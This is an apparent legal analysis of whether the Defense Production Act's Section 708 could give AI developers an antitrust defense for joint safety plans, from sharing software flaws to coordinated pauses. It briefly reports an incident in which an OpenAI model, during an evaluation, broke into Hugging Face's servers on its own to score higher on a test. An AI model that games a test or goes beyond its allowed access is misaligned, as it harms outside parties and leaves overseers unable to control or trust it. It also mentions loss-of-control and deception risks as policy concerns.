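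Government practice is consistent with the text of Section 708, which doesn't require a declared emergency. The government keeps standing agreements with shipping companies in peacetime so that it can use their vessels in a war. The COVID-19 agreements did follow an emergency declaration, which President Trump issued on March 13, 2020, two weeks before he delegated his Section 708 authority over the pandemic response. But the delegation was a separate step, and Section 708 didn't make it depend on the declaration. His munitions determination of June 2026 cited production bottlenecks rather than an emergency.

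An AI developer that delays a model may break promises to customers expecting it, or to a cloud provider it had agreed to rent computing power from. If the delay comes before any attack or accident, the developer may be unable to show that it acted "during an emergency", and it would then have no contract defense under Section 708. Section 707 protects companies that comply with a "rule, regulation, or order" under the Act, but a voluntary agreement doesn't obviously count as any of these. Developers planning a coordinated pause would be wise to put a clause allowing for it in their contracts.

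### Does preparedness presuppose an emergency?

An opponent of an AI agreement could accept all this and still argue that officials must have some foreseeable emergency in mind. The threat finding refers to the national defense "or its preparedness programs", and people prepare for something in particular. Congress's findings in Section 2 of the *Defense Production Act of 1950* also include the need to develop production for defense needs "that can result from emergency conditions". The shipping agreements fit this view well because they are preparations for war. On this argument, competitors may use Section 708 to prepare for a recognizable kind of crisis, but not to manage a technology indefinitely because it worries people.

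The section's history counts against requiring every agreement to serve a preparedness program. Until 2009, a voluntary agreement had to help provide for the country's defense "through the development of preparedness programs" and the expansion of supply beyond essential civilian needs. Congress replaced that language with "national defense," and the old wording remains only in the section's heading in the U.S. Code. A court that imposed the requirement would be restoring words that Congress deleted. The deletion also rebuts most of the argument that an agreement must increase the supply of something.

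The threat finding still mentions preparedness programs, but only as an alternative to the national defense itself. The findings in Section 2 also mention domestic emergencies and international threats separately. In the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, the domestic industrial base consists of sources that can meet defense requirements "during peacetime, national emergency, or war".

Even if a court accepted the opponent's argument, supporters would only have to show a foreseeable emergency, which is much easier to show than a declared one. If hackers could use an AI model to shut down hospitals, the resulting emergency would be easy to describe, so an agreement to hold back the model while hospitals installed fixes would meet that test. An agreement to slow down AI development in general probably wouldn't, but it would already have trouble with the requirement that the threat be "direct". The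 opponent's argument is stronger when supporters rely on emergency preparedness under the Stafford Act, where they need an anticipated hazard anyway.

So a sponsor should name the emergency that an agreement is meant to prevent or prepare for. This is good drafting but probably not a legal requirement.

### The sunset clause

Congress has never made most of the Act permanent. Section 717 (*Termination of chapter* in the U.S. Code) ends Titles I, III and VII on a fixed date, except for four sections: Section 707, Section 708, one section in Title I, and the section on reviewing foreign takeovers of American companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) confirms that the sunset doesn't apply to these four.

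Congress exempted Section 708 from the sunset clause in 1971, the section on foreign takeovers in 1991 and Section 707 in 2003. It never exempted Section 702, which defines national defense, and a note under that section in the U.S. Code refers to the sunset clause.

This may well be an oversight. Section 708 survives a lapse, including its own definitions of "antitrust laws" and "plan of action", but it takes the meaning of "national defense" from Section 702. During a lapse, the government can therefore still approve agreements that help provide for the national defense, but no definition of that term is in force. The Act's definitions of critical infrastructure and homeland security lapse too.

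Congress has moved the expiry date three times since it let the Act lapse in 2025.

| Expiry date | Law that set it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | Defense authorization act of 2018 | Congress missed the date, and most of the Act lapsed |
| January 30, 2026 | Funding law of November 2025 | Congress moved the date before it arrived |
| September 30, 2026 | Defense authorization act of December 2025 | Congress moved the date again |
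| December 11, 2026 | Stopgap funding law of September 2026 | Still the expiry date in early December |

The lapse ended on November 12, 2025, when President Trump signed a funding law (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 5371 Signed into Law*, 2025).

The current expiration date comes from Section 2004 of the latest stopgap law, which replaced "September 30, 2026" with "December 11, 2026" in the sunset clause. The Congressional Record (2026) prints the text the House considered on September 1. *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* (2026), from the trade association ASA, reports that the House approved it 370 to 48. Trump signed it the next day, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

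No later extension appears to have become law by early December. H.R. 7688 would keep the expiring parts of the Act in force until September 30, 2031, but it hasn't passed. Congress has to deal with government funding by December 11 and could easily attach another short extension to whatever it passes. That seems the most likely outcome because Congress has extended parts of the Act so often, but it missed the deadline only last year.

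### What happened in the 2025 lapse

The lapse lasted about six weeks and offers little guidance, because no agency seems to have explained publicly what "national defense" meant in Section 708 while the definition was not in force.

Lawyers were mostly interested in government contracts. *Defense Production Act Lapse*, an alert from the law firm Haynes Boone, advised companies to keep performing their existing priority contracts because the sunset clause preserves those obligations. Agencies couldn't issue new priority contracts until Congress acted. The firm also noted that Section 707's liability protection had survived. The alert didn't discuss Section 708 or the definition of national defense.

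The Department of Energy might have had to face the question, because it was working on its nuclear fuel agreement during the lapse. But it had issued its procedural rules before the lapse and published the draft agreement five days after it ended, so the definition was in force for both steps.

### What would "national defense" mean in a lapse?

A court that had to decide could give the term its last statutory meaning, its ordinary meaning, or a meaning drawn from the findings in Section 2, which don't expire because they come before Title I.

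The last statutory meaning is probably the best choice. Congress has kept Section 708 out of the sunset for more than fifty years while defining its most important term elsewhere. Congress is unlikely to have wanted the section's scope to change whenever it missed a deadline and change back a few weeks later.

The sunset clause itself offers some support for this. It is part of Title VII, and Congress exempted only one subsection of the clause, an unrelated one about payments to milk cooperatives. Read literally, the rest of the clause would expire along with the Act. That includes the subsection that preserves existing contracts after the Act expires, which would then be useless. Haynes Boone relied on that subsection during the 2025 lapse without apparent concern. If lawyers can use it after the expiry date, a court can presumably still consult an expired definition to interpret a section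 that remains in force.

An opponent would reply that "terminate" must have some effect, and that Congress has exempted particular sections three times, so it could have exempted the definition too but didn't. This argument is reasonable, and a court that prefers to read statutes strictly might accept it.

It would then probably turn to ordinary meaning, which would weaken the case for covering AI safety. Most people take "national defense" to mean protecting the country against hostile attack, chiefly by military means. A foreign government's use of an AI model against the power grid would fit, and a terrorist's engineered virus probably would too, but an accident with no attacker probably wouldn't. Supporters of coverage could no longer cite "critical infrastructure protection", their best basis for covering accidents. They would gain a little because an activity wouldn't have to belong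 to a listed program.

The findings could make this result less severe, since their mention of man-caused disasters supports a meaning wider than military defense. But the finding on critical infrastructure refers to protecting it "under emergency conditions". Without the broader definition, an opponent could rely more on those words to argue that protecting infrastructure counts as national defense only in an emergency, even though Section 708 contains no such requirement.

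### Agreements that run into a lapse

An agreement that officials approved before a lapse should be fairly safe, because a court would presumably apply the definition in force on the day of approval. A plan of action and a renewal after five years are more exposed, because both need their own approvals, which officials might have to give during a lapse.

A plaintiff might also cite a 1975 provision that the U.S. Code still prints in the notes to Section 708. In it, Congress wrote that nothing in the Act should be read as granting immunity for acts "subsequent to the expiration or repeal" of the Act. A plaintiff could argue that a lapse is an expiration, so the defense stops even for an agreement with every approval.

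This argument seems weak, because the Act as a whole doesn't expire while Section 708 and several other parts remain in force. Congress had exempted Section 708 from the sunset only four years earlier, and it is unlikely to have taken away most of the benefit in a provision about existing agreements. But the company has the burden of proving its defense, so its lawyers would need to prepare an answer.

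Congress can close a lapse in the Act retroactively. The Act lapsed in October 1990, and in August 1991 Congress passed an extension backdated to the day of the lapse. The notes in the U.S. Code show that it did the same for two shorter gaps in 1991 and 1992. Backdating would restore the definition for the missing period and probably validate a plan that officials approved during the lapse, but companies can't count on Congress to backdate an extension when they sign.

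It is safer for officials to complete every approval while the definition is in force, but that may be hard. The nuclear fuel agreement took eleven months, and in that time Congress missed one expiry date and moved another. An AI agreement that took as long could easily run into the same problem.

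## Which AI safety plans could pass, and which could not?

Suppose that the leading American developers brought five plans to Washington and asked for a Section 708 agreement on each:

- Plan A: they share the software flaws that their models find, and signs that someone is attacking.
- Plan B: they jointly test models for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon.
- Plan C: they adopt a common standard for protecting model weights from theft. The weights are the trained parameters, which a thief would need to run a copy.
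- Plan D: they agree to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one.
- Plan E: they all pause when a model crosses an agreed danger threshold.

Officials could fairly easily treat Plans A to C as national defense, but the companies could mostly carry them out without Section 708. The waiting period and the pause pose much more antitrust risk and are harder to fit into the definition.

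### What the Attorney General would have to rule out

To make the necessity finding, the Attorney General must rule out achieving the purpose "without any voluntary agreement", but it's unclear what that phrase covers. It could mean any agreement between companies, including one to swap attack data under another statute. Other antitrust exemptions would then be irrelevant, and the Attorney General could approve many plans that need more than one company. If the phrase means only an agreement under Section 708, the Attorney General has to ask whether the companies could lawfully cooperate without that section.

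The narrower meaning seems better because Congress uses the term throughout Section 708 for agreements made under it, and because it would be strange to give an antitrust defense to companies that don't need one. So the companies' other options matter.

AI companies could coordinate under ordinary antitrust law. Felstead thinks they would probably win any lawsuit over information sharing or joint testing, though winning might take years.

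A company that wants more reassurance about antitrust risk can describe its plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, which states whether the Department currently intends to sue. A favorable letter doesn't bind states or private plaintiffs, and it can take months. One antitrust expert who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce hoped for "prompt (!)" responses. But the nuclear fuel agreement under Section 708 took eleven months, so speed is hardly a reason to prefer that route.

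The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers more to companies that do research together. Companies need a contract to be guaranteed review under the rule of reason, and they must notify the Justice Department and the FTC to limit the damages they could owe. Companies that win in court may also recover their legal fees. Just Security objects that formal contracts often don't suit fast-moving research. That is fair, but Section 708 requires far more paperwork.

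Congress went further for cyber threats. Under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, companies don't violate the antitrust laws when they exchange a "cyber threat indicator or defensive measure" for cybersecurity purposes, or when they help each other prevent, investigate or mitigate a threat. Where this exemption applies, it is simpler to use than Section 708, which makes a company prove that it and the government followed a long list of rules.

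The government could also require the step by law, since a company that obeys a legal requirement isn't conspiring with its rivals. Felstead calls a statute the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. Regulation is the best alternative in principle, but it is probably also the easiest to dismiss in a finding, because an Attorney General could fairly say that a law that hasn't been passed isn't a reasonable way to protect anyone this year.

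Felstead suggests that Congress amend the research statute to permit output limits that demonstrably reduce a risk, if the companies agree on them through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. He also wants an exemption, modeled on the 2015 law, for sharing information about frontier AI risks, and new federal guidelines with a safe harbor for safety research. The guidelines that the agencies withdrew in 2024 included a "safety zone" for companies that together held no more than 20% of a market, but he notes that this limit would be of little use to frontier developers.

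If Congress adopted either of Felstead's legislative proposals, companies would have a simpler route than Section 708, so the Attorney General would find it harder to approve some Section 708 agreements. The bill that four members introduced in July 2026 would have the same effect, even for coordinated delays, if the companies could prove that they acted in good faith and only to address the risks the bill lists.

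### Sharing software flaws

Plan A is close to the most straightforward kind of critical infrastructure protection. The threat is that models find software flaws faster than hospitals, utilities and banks can fix them. A developer whose model finds a flaw in widely used software could warn other developers, who could then stop their own models from exploiting it and help get it fixed.

But the 2015 law already seems to cover most of this, because its definition of a cyber threat indicator includes a security vulnerability. Members of the Frontier Model Forum announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025 without using Section 708, and the President's June 2026 order created a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws. An Attorney General who took the necessity test seriously would struggle to explain why the country also needed a Section 708 agreement.

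That could change if Congress let the 2015 law's protections lapse on December 11, 2026, when the stopgap that DiMolfetta describes runs out. The Defense Production Act's definition of national defense expires on the same day. If Congress renewed neither, the developers would lose both their exemption and the legal basis for the best argument for replacing it.

Section 708 might be more useful against distillation. Developers could catch more of it by sharing account details, network origins and patterns of suspicious behavior. Copying a model through an ordinary paid account may not be a cybersecurity threat under the 2015 law, so companies have more reason to want the defense in section 708. But distillation doesn't degrade anyone's infrastructure either, so a sponsor would have to argue from what people might later do with the copy.

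### Joint testing for help with biological weapons

Plan B belongs under homeland security because it aims to stop terrorists from using a model to make a pathogen. As with any plan on that basis, the finding would need good evidence that a model gives terrorists real help.

Felstead concludes that developers who jointly design and run safety tests would likely qualify under the research statute. The statute covers "experimentation" and the "systematic study of phenomena". It also mentions the "testing of models", although Congress presumably meant physical prototypes.

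Each developer could also give its model separately to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would restrict competition even less. The developers would then have to justify testing each other's models as well. They could reasonably argue that each company has its own methods and blind spots, but a rival that tests an unreleased model also learns how good it is and perhaps when it will go on sale. The Attorney General could reasonably tell the companies to pool their tests and let the center run them.

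Section 708 would still give the companies added protection. Under the research statute, they could lose a case if a court thought their work did more harm than good to competition. They would win that case under Section 708 if they had kept to an approved plan and followed the rules. For joint testing alone, though, the chance of losing under the research statute is already small.

The plan becomes riskier if the developers agree on what to do when a model fails. Agreeing not to release the model would restrict distribution, which the research statute excludes, and would make the plan a version of Plan E.

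### A common standard for protecting model weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's monitoring and can train away its refusals. A common security standard for models that can attack networks would be critical infrastructure protection, because it would keep them away from people who might use them against power companies or banks. The standard would fit under homeland security for models that can help make a pathogen. It would be harder to justify for models with neither ability, since their theft mostly hurts the owner.

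The obvious alternative is a formal standards body, which Herbert Hovenkamp and one of the Chamber's respondents both favor. The research statute guarantees that courts will judge such a body under the rule of reason while it develops a standard. That guarantee doesn't cover the participating companies, so their lawyers could still want more protection, but courts usually judge them under the rule of reason anyway. The government could also publish a standard and let each developer adopt it separately, so the companies might not need an agreement.

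Plan C would need Section 708 more if the companies agreed to enforce the standard, for example by refusing to rent computers from any cloud provider that didn't meet it. Courts can treat a joint refusal to deal as a boycott, and some boycotts are illegal per se. An Attorney General would want to know why each developer couldn't choose a secure provider for itself. The companies could reasonably answer that secure providers cost more, so a company that chose one on its own would be at a disadvantage, but that answer would bring the plan closer to the kind of restraint that antitrust officials dislike.

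### Can a production statute approve producing less?

Companies would mostly do something useful under Plans A to C, but they would hold back under the waiting period or the pause. An opponent of those two plans could argue that a law called the Defense Production Act can't authorize agreements to produce less. The section's title in govinfo's *Title 50—War and National Defense* still refers to production capacity, which supports this objection.

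Before 2009, an objection to a coordinated pause would probably have succeeded, because an agreement then had to serve "the expansion of productive capacity and supply", and a pause would not expand either.

The *Defense Production Act Reauthorization of 2009* (U.S. Congress, 2009) removed those words. An agreement now has to "help provide for the national defense", and a company can do that by withholding something dangerous as well as by making something useful. Congress headed the amendment "Voluntary agreements and plans of action for national defense", without mentioning production, but kept the heading "Expansion of productive capacity and supply" when it rewrote Title III, on loans and purchases, in the same law. This suggests that the old title of Section 708 is a leftover.

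Opponents could cite the findings that Congress rewrote in 2009, which are mostly about what industry can supply. But one finding allows for "the diversion of certain materials and facilities from ordinary use" to national defense, as when a factory fills a military order before its other customers' orders. A sponsor could make a pause look more like such a diversion by having the developers use their idle computing power to find and fix software flaws. The agreement would then supply something, and the public would get more from the pause.

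Section 708's early history also helps supporters. In 1951, banks and other lenders joined a program under the section to hold back loans that might feed inflation. Congress barred the approval of further "voluntary credit control agreements" after June 30, 1952, according to the amendment notes on govinfo. It would hardly have needed that bar if the section could never cover an agreement to supply less. However, the precedent is old, and lending less served one of the original Act's stated aims, since the Act had a separate title on controlling credit. The precedent supports using Section 708 for agreements to hold back supply, but it doesn't make AI safety part of national defense.

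A plaintiff might argue more narrowly that a company that doesn't train a model has taken no action. Until 1991, the antitrust defense covered "any act or omission to act", but it now covers "any action taken". This argument seems weak, because antitrust law condemns the agreement, and making and carrying out an agreement are actions. Another part of Section 708 ends the protection for any "act or omission" after officials terminate an agreement, which implies that the protection covered omissions until then. Drafters could still avoid the problem by requiring positive steps, such as a weekly report from each company that it has stopped training.

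The production objection is therefore not a good reason to reject Plans D and E. Their difficulties lie in the definition and the alternatives.

### Waiting before a new model helps build the next

Plan D comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In September 2026, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. In November, he proposed the waiting period in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and he wants the government to require it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists the waiting period among Amodei's principles for legislation, as a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human help. If Congress didn't act, the developers might try a private agreement.

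The plan is meant to address loss of control, which the definition covers badly. A sponsor would have to argue that a new model might help build a successor that nobody could control, that the successor would then damage vital networks, and that waiting two or three months would make this less likely. That would be hard to call a "direct" threat. The usual argument for a delay, that hospitals and utilities need time to install fixes, doesn't help because the wait applies only to the developer's own research, so a company could sell the model to the public on the first day and still keep its promise.

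An incident in mid-2026 gives the plan some support. During an evaluation, an OpenAI model broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the model acted on its own to score higher on a cybersecurity test. So a model has now attacked someone else's network without instructions from a hacker. But Hugging Face isn't a power company, and the model was trying to pass a test, not design its successor. The incident is better evidence for an agreement on how to contain models during testing.

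The plan may also do too little to count as necessary. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added the wait to a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project and found that it would delay superintelligence by about four months, because researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the one being held back. All such forecasts depend heavily on their assumptions, but this reason for expecting a small effect is plausible. However, an agreement only has to "help", and four extra months could be valuable if developers used them well.

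Companies could also make separate promises, which need no agreement. Anthropic has promised not to use a new frontier model for research on improving AI capabilities during the first 14 days after training it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes this promise and calls it inadequate. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 14-day wait would gain 37 days. The Attorney General could find that separate promises are too short and too easy to abandon, and might well be right. But the finding would rest on a purpose that doesn't clearly count as national defense, so the plan would probably fail as it stands.

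### Pausing at a danger threshold

Whether Plan E fits the definition depends on what triggers the pause. Pausing when a model passes the NSA's threshold for cyber capabilities protects critical infrastructure, and pausing when a model gives real help with a biological weapon prevents terrorism. But developers who pause because a model deceives them or can do most AI research by itself will have trouble finding a match on the definition's list. A test result on hacking or pathogens also gives the President an existing condition to cite in the threat finding. A pause can therefore be a better candidate than the waiting period, even though it restrains the companies more.

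The Attorney General would probably narrow Alaga and Schuett's plan, which would stop training, release and even the publication of related research. If the danger is that hackers will use the model, the companies could delay its release and continue their research. If the danger is that the model will break out during testing, as OpenAI's did, the case for also stopping training is stronger, but the companies might only need better containment.

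A company can also pause alone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face breach forced the company to pause its own training. The Attorney General would have to explain why pausing alone isn't enough. Felstead quotes Anthropic's answer that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without giving the world time to deliberate. If several companies have models that can attack networks, a hacker needs access to only one, so hospitals gain little time unless all the companies delay release.

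Anthropic has also said that a credible pause needs well-resourced developers in several countries to take part. Section 708 can't bring in Chinese developers, which limits how long an American pause could be useful. Just Security cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber capabilities in mid-2026. A delay of a month or two could give operators time to install fixes before anyone else had a comparable model, but others would probably catch up during a delay of a year.

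Section 708 would settle who decides when a pause starts and ends, which is one of the hardest problems in designing one. The government has to supervise the agreement anyway, so the responsible official could make both decisions using the NSA's tests. That would make it harder for a company to prolong the pause for business reasons.

A short, joint delay in releasing models above a set level of cyber capability could therefore pass. An open-ended pause in training, prompted by general concern about advanced AI, would almost certainly fail if the Attorney General applied the test honestly.

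Both would currently face political resistance. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. According to the headline, the administration sees the request as an attempt to keep competitors out. No Section 708 agreement can begin without the President, so this view could stop a pause before anyone considers whether it meets the definition of national defense.

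### The plans that most need a defense

AI companies that discuss slowing down already risk antitrust suits. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's AI company SpaceXAI in September 2026. They allege that the companies agreed to slow AI development, and they cite public statements as evidence. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) describes the alleged victims as paying subscribers.

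The plaintiffs would still have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and executives who publicly favor the same policy haven't necessarily made one. But a signed contract for Plan D or E would prove it. The companies couldn't use Section 708 as a defense afterward, because the President has to initiate the agreement.

No similar case over sharing software flaws is publicly known, and it would be a strange one to bring. The definition favors plans that protect something specific from a specific danger, but Congress and the courts have usually been lenient about that kind of cooperation, so the companies have ways to do it without Section 708. Their lawyers worry most about agreements to slow down, but the usual reasons for slowing down are too general for the definition.

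The best exception is the short release delay for models that can attack networks. It fits the definition reasonably well, and without a legal defense it carries a serious risk of per se condemnation. If the developers could propose only one plan to the federal government, it should probably be this one.

| Plan | Part of the definition | Threat | Main alternative | Need for the defense | Likely result |
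|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Share software flaws and attack indicators | Critical infrastructure protection | Models find flaws faster than operators fix them | 2015 cybersecurity exemption | Low while the 2015 law lasts | Fits, but hard to call necessary |
| B. Test jointly for help with biological weapons | Homeland security | A terrorist uses a model to make a pathogen | Research statute, or separate government testing | Low | Could pass with good evidence, but adds little |
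| C. Adopt a standard for protecting weights | Critical infrastructure protection or homeland security | A thief runs a dangerous model without safeguards | Standards body or government standard | Low, unless the companies enforce it jointly | Could pass for dangerous models, but adds little |
| D. Wait 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next | Critical infrastructure protection, at a stretch | Developers lose control of a later model | Separate promises, or a law | High | Probably fails |
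| E. Pause at a danger threshold | Depends on the trigger | A model can attack networks or help make a pathogen | Separate pauses, a shorter release delay, or a law | Very high | A short release delay could pass; a general training pause would fail |

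## Has the Act been applied to AI before, and would a court accept a new finding?

Even if the government approved a short delay in releasing a dangerous model, the companies' legal defense would depend on a court accepting that the delay served the national defense. The government has used the Act on AI developers once and threatened to use it a second time. Neither episode led to a ruling on what "national defense" means, so a judge would have to rely mostly on cases about other laws.

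### Biden's reporting order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning powerful general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy, or public health or safety. The reports had to cover the companies' training runs, their protection of model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave.

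Until the department set its own threshold, the order covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, more than any developer was publicly known to have used at the time. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report. Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, called this mandate the order's main 90-day goal, although the companies didn't yet have to follow a common testing standard.

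The legal basis was the Act's power to collect information. The order's stated aim was the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defense and the protection of critical infrastructure. This wording treated safety as a quality of the AI being supplied. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, arguing that defense manufacturers were coming to depend on such models.

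Republicans called the order "overreach", and critics such as Mehra argued that the general harms of AI fall outside the definition of national defense. The order did go beyond the definition's clearest cases. Its examples of dangerous abilities included helping people make biological weapons and carry out cyberattacks, but also evading human control through deception. That last example is the closest thing to an official precedent for using the Act to deal with loss of control.

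Using the Act to collect information about AI isn't a strong precedent for using Section 708. The President can collect information that is useful for administering the Act, and officials can reasonably ask whether a technology matters to national defense. An agreement under Section 708 has to help provide for national defense, so the government needs to know that the technology matters before it approves one.

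President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, along with dozens of Biden's other orders, and gave no view on what the Act allows. By then, the Commerce Department had not adopted its proposed rule, and no court had decided whether the reporting requirement was lawful.

The order still has some value for supporters of an AI agreement. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, argues that the order makes it harder for a company to claim that the Act doesn't cover AI at all. But he adds that even if the Act covers AI, a particular demand under it may not be lawful.

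### Hegseth's threat against Anthropic

He was writing about a much more aggressive use of the Act. In late 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei on February 24, 2026, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to drop those too. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Hegseth threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk or to use the Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

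Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I. Rozenshtein says Title I would clearly let the government put its orders for Claude ahead of other customers', but the government's power under Title I to force a company to accept new work, or to control how the company's products are distributed, is much less tested. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) note in *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* that courts have rarely had to examine the distribution power since the Korean War.

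According to Rozenshtein, the result would have depended on what the government demanded. If the government wanted the same model without the contract's restrictions, it could argue that it was changing only the terms of sale. Title I lets the President allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary, and Rozenshtein thinks this broad wording slightly favors the government. Anthropic could answer that it sold no unrestricted version to anyone, and that the Act's regulations normally let a company refuse an order for something it doesn't supply.

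If the government wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove its safeguards, the result would look much more like a new product. The government could point out that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing a critical technology item. But James Baker, who wrote CSET's paper on the Act, thinks Congress should have said so clearly if it wanted companies to make things they don't ordinarily make. Forced retraining could also violate the First Amendment if a developer's choices about how its model behaves count as expression, which is unsettled.

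None of this analysis depended on the definition of national defense, because supplying AI to the armed forces for military operations is about as close to the core of the term as an AI company can get. The hard question was how much the government could compel. A voluntary safety agreement compels nobody, but its connection to defense is less obvious, so the definition matters more.

### How the dispute ended

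Amodei publicly refused the demand on February 26. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, concluded that the administration had apparently dropped its threat to use the Act. They pointed out that the threat was hard to reconcile with the designation, since the first assumed that Claude was essential to the military and the second that it was too dangerous to keep.

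Anthropic brought two cases, because Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its criticism and that the company didn't meet the first law's definition of a supply chain risk. On September 25, a divided appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the exclusion under the second law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), holding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a security risk.

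On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the second case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive branch. The request was still pending on November 20.

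Neither court had to interpret the Defense Production Act, because Hegseth never carried out the threat. But the two decisions show how judges have recently treated security findings about an AI company, which helps predict how a court would treat a finding under Section 708.

### How a challenge would reach a court

Suppose four developers agree, with the government's approval, to wait 45 days before releasing any model above a certain level of cyber capability. A customer that wanted one of the models, or a state attorney general acting for residents, could bring an antitrust suit. A rival would have more trouble, because a company usually gains when its competitors sell less. It would have a better case if the agreement denied it something, such as access to cloud computing.

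The developers would then raise Section 708 as a defense. They would have to prove that the government approved the agreement in accordance with the section, so the plaintiff could challenge that defense in two main ways. The plaintiff could dispute the facts, arguing that the models posed no real threat or that a less restrictive plan would have worked, or accept the facts and argue that the agreement did not serve "national defense" as Congress defined it.

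A private plaintiff generally has four years to sue for antitrust damages, so a different administration could be in office when the suit is filed. That administration might not help the companies defend its predecessor's decision.

An opponent could also sue the government soon after the approval. The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts set aside agency decisions that are arbitrary or contrary to law. The President isn't an agency under that act, but the Attorney General and the sponsoring official act for agencies, so the suit would mainly challenge their decisions. The opponent would still need to show that the approval caused it concrete harm.

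### Would a court second-guess the threat?

Courts are reluctant to review a judgment that Congress has left to the President's discretion. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), Senator Arlen Specter and others tried to stop the closure of the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard, arguing that officials had broken the rules for choosing bases to close. The Supreme Court refused to review the President's decision because the statute didn't limit his discretion to approve or reject the recommended list of closures.

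Section 708 gives the President less freedom than that, since it requires a finding about a threat. But the companies could cite *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), which did involve a finding. Federal immigration law lets the President suspend the entry of foreigners if he "finds" that it would be detrimental to the United States. Trump used this power to restrict entry from several mostly Muslim countries, and the Supreme Court upheld the restrictions by five votes to four. The Court assumed it could review them but declined to examine closely how persuasive his reasons were.

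The companies' position would be slightly weaker than the government's in *Hawaii*. That case concerned foreigners' entry into the country, where presidents have long had unusual freedom, whereas Section 708 takes an ordinary legal remedy away from American customers. Trump also issued his order after a worldwide review and explained his reasons in it at some length. A one-sentence finding about AI would give a judge less to defer to.

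Even so, the threat finding should usually survive. Section 708 sets a low bar for it, and it would be hard to prove that models able to attack networks could not pose a threat. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) reports that the majority in the Washington case called for "more deference" to the Pentagon on national security assessments. CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in court and strongly criticizes the decision.

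Judge Lin accepted that the government deserves deference on security but still ruled against it. She called its record "slim" because its entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum that came after two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging. She also noted that the government kept trying to make a deal with Anthropic immediately after calling it a risk, and that Hegseth had threatened days earlier to treat the company as essential to national security. She could see from this that the government hadn't acted as though it believed its own finding, without having to judge the danger herself.

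A plaintiff could try the same approach against an AI agreement. If the Trump administration approved a pause a few months after reportedly dismissing the developers' request for an antitrust exemption, it would need to explain what had changed, and new test results would be a good answer.

### The Attorney General's finding

The necessity finding has less protection from judicial review than the President's finding, because an agency official makes it and it depends on comparing alternatives, which judges do fairly often. The law at issue in the Washington case similarly requires an official to find that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available" before excluding a supplier. The D.C. Circuit still upheld the exclusion, which suggests that a court might accept the Attorney General's view on whether a less restrictive agreement would be enough, if the record supports it.

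The notices for the nuclear fuel agreement show how little reasoning the government may publish. If an AI notice were equally brief and the private record contained no better reasoning, a judge could find the decision arbitrary. The judge might then send it back for a proper explanation. The government could manage that, but the result could be much worse for companies that had already delayed their models and needed a valid approval to defend themselves.

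Section 707 protects companies that comply with an order under the Act, even if a court later declares the order invalid. Section 708 does not expressly protect companies that rely on an invalid approval. They could argue that it would be unfair to hold them liable for the government's mistake, and many judges would sympathize, but Congress wrote that protection into section 707 and could have done the same in section 708.

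### Who decides what "national defense" means?

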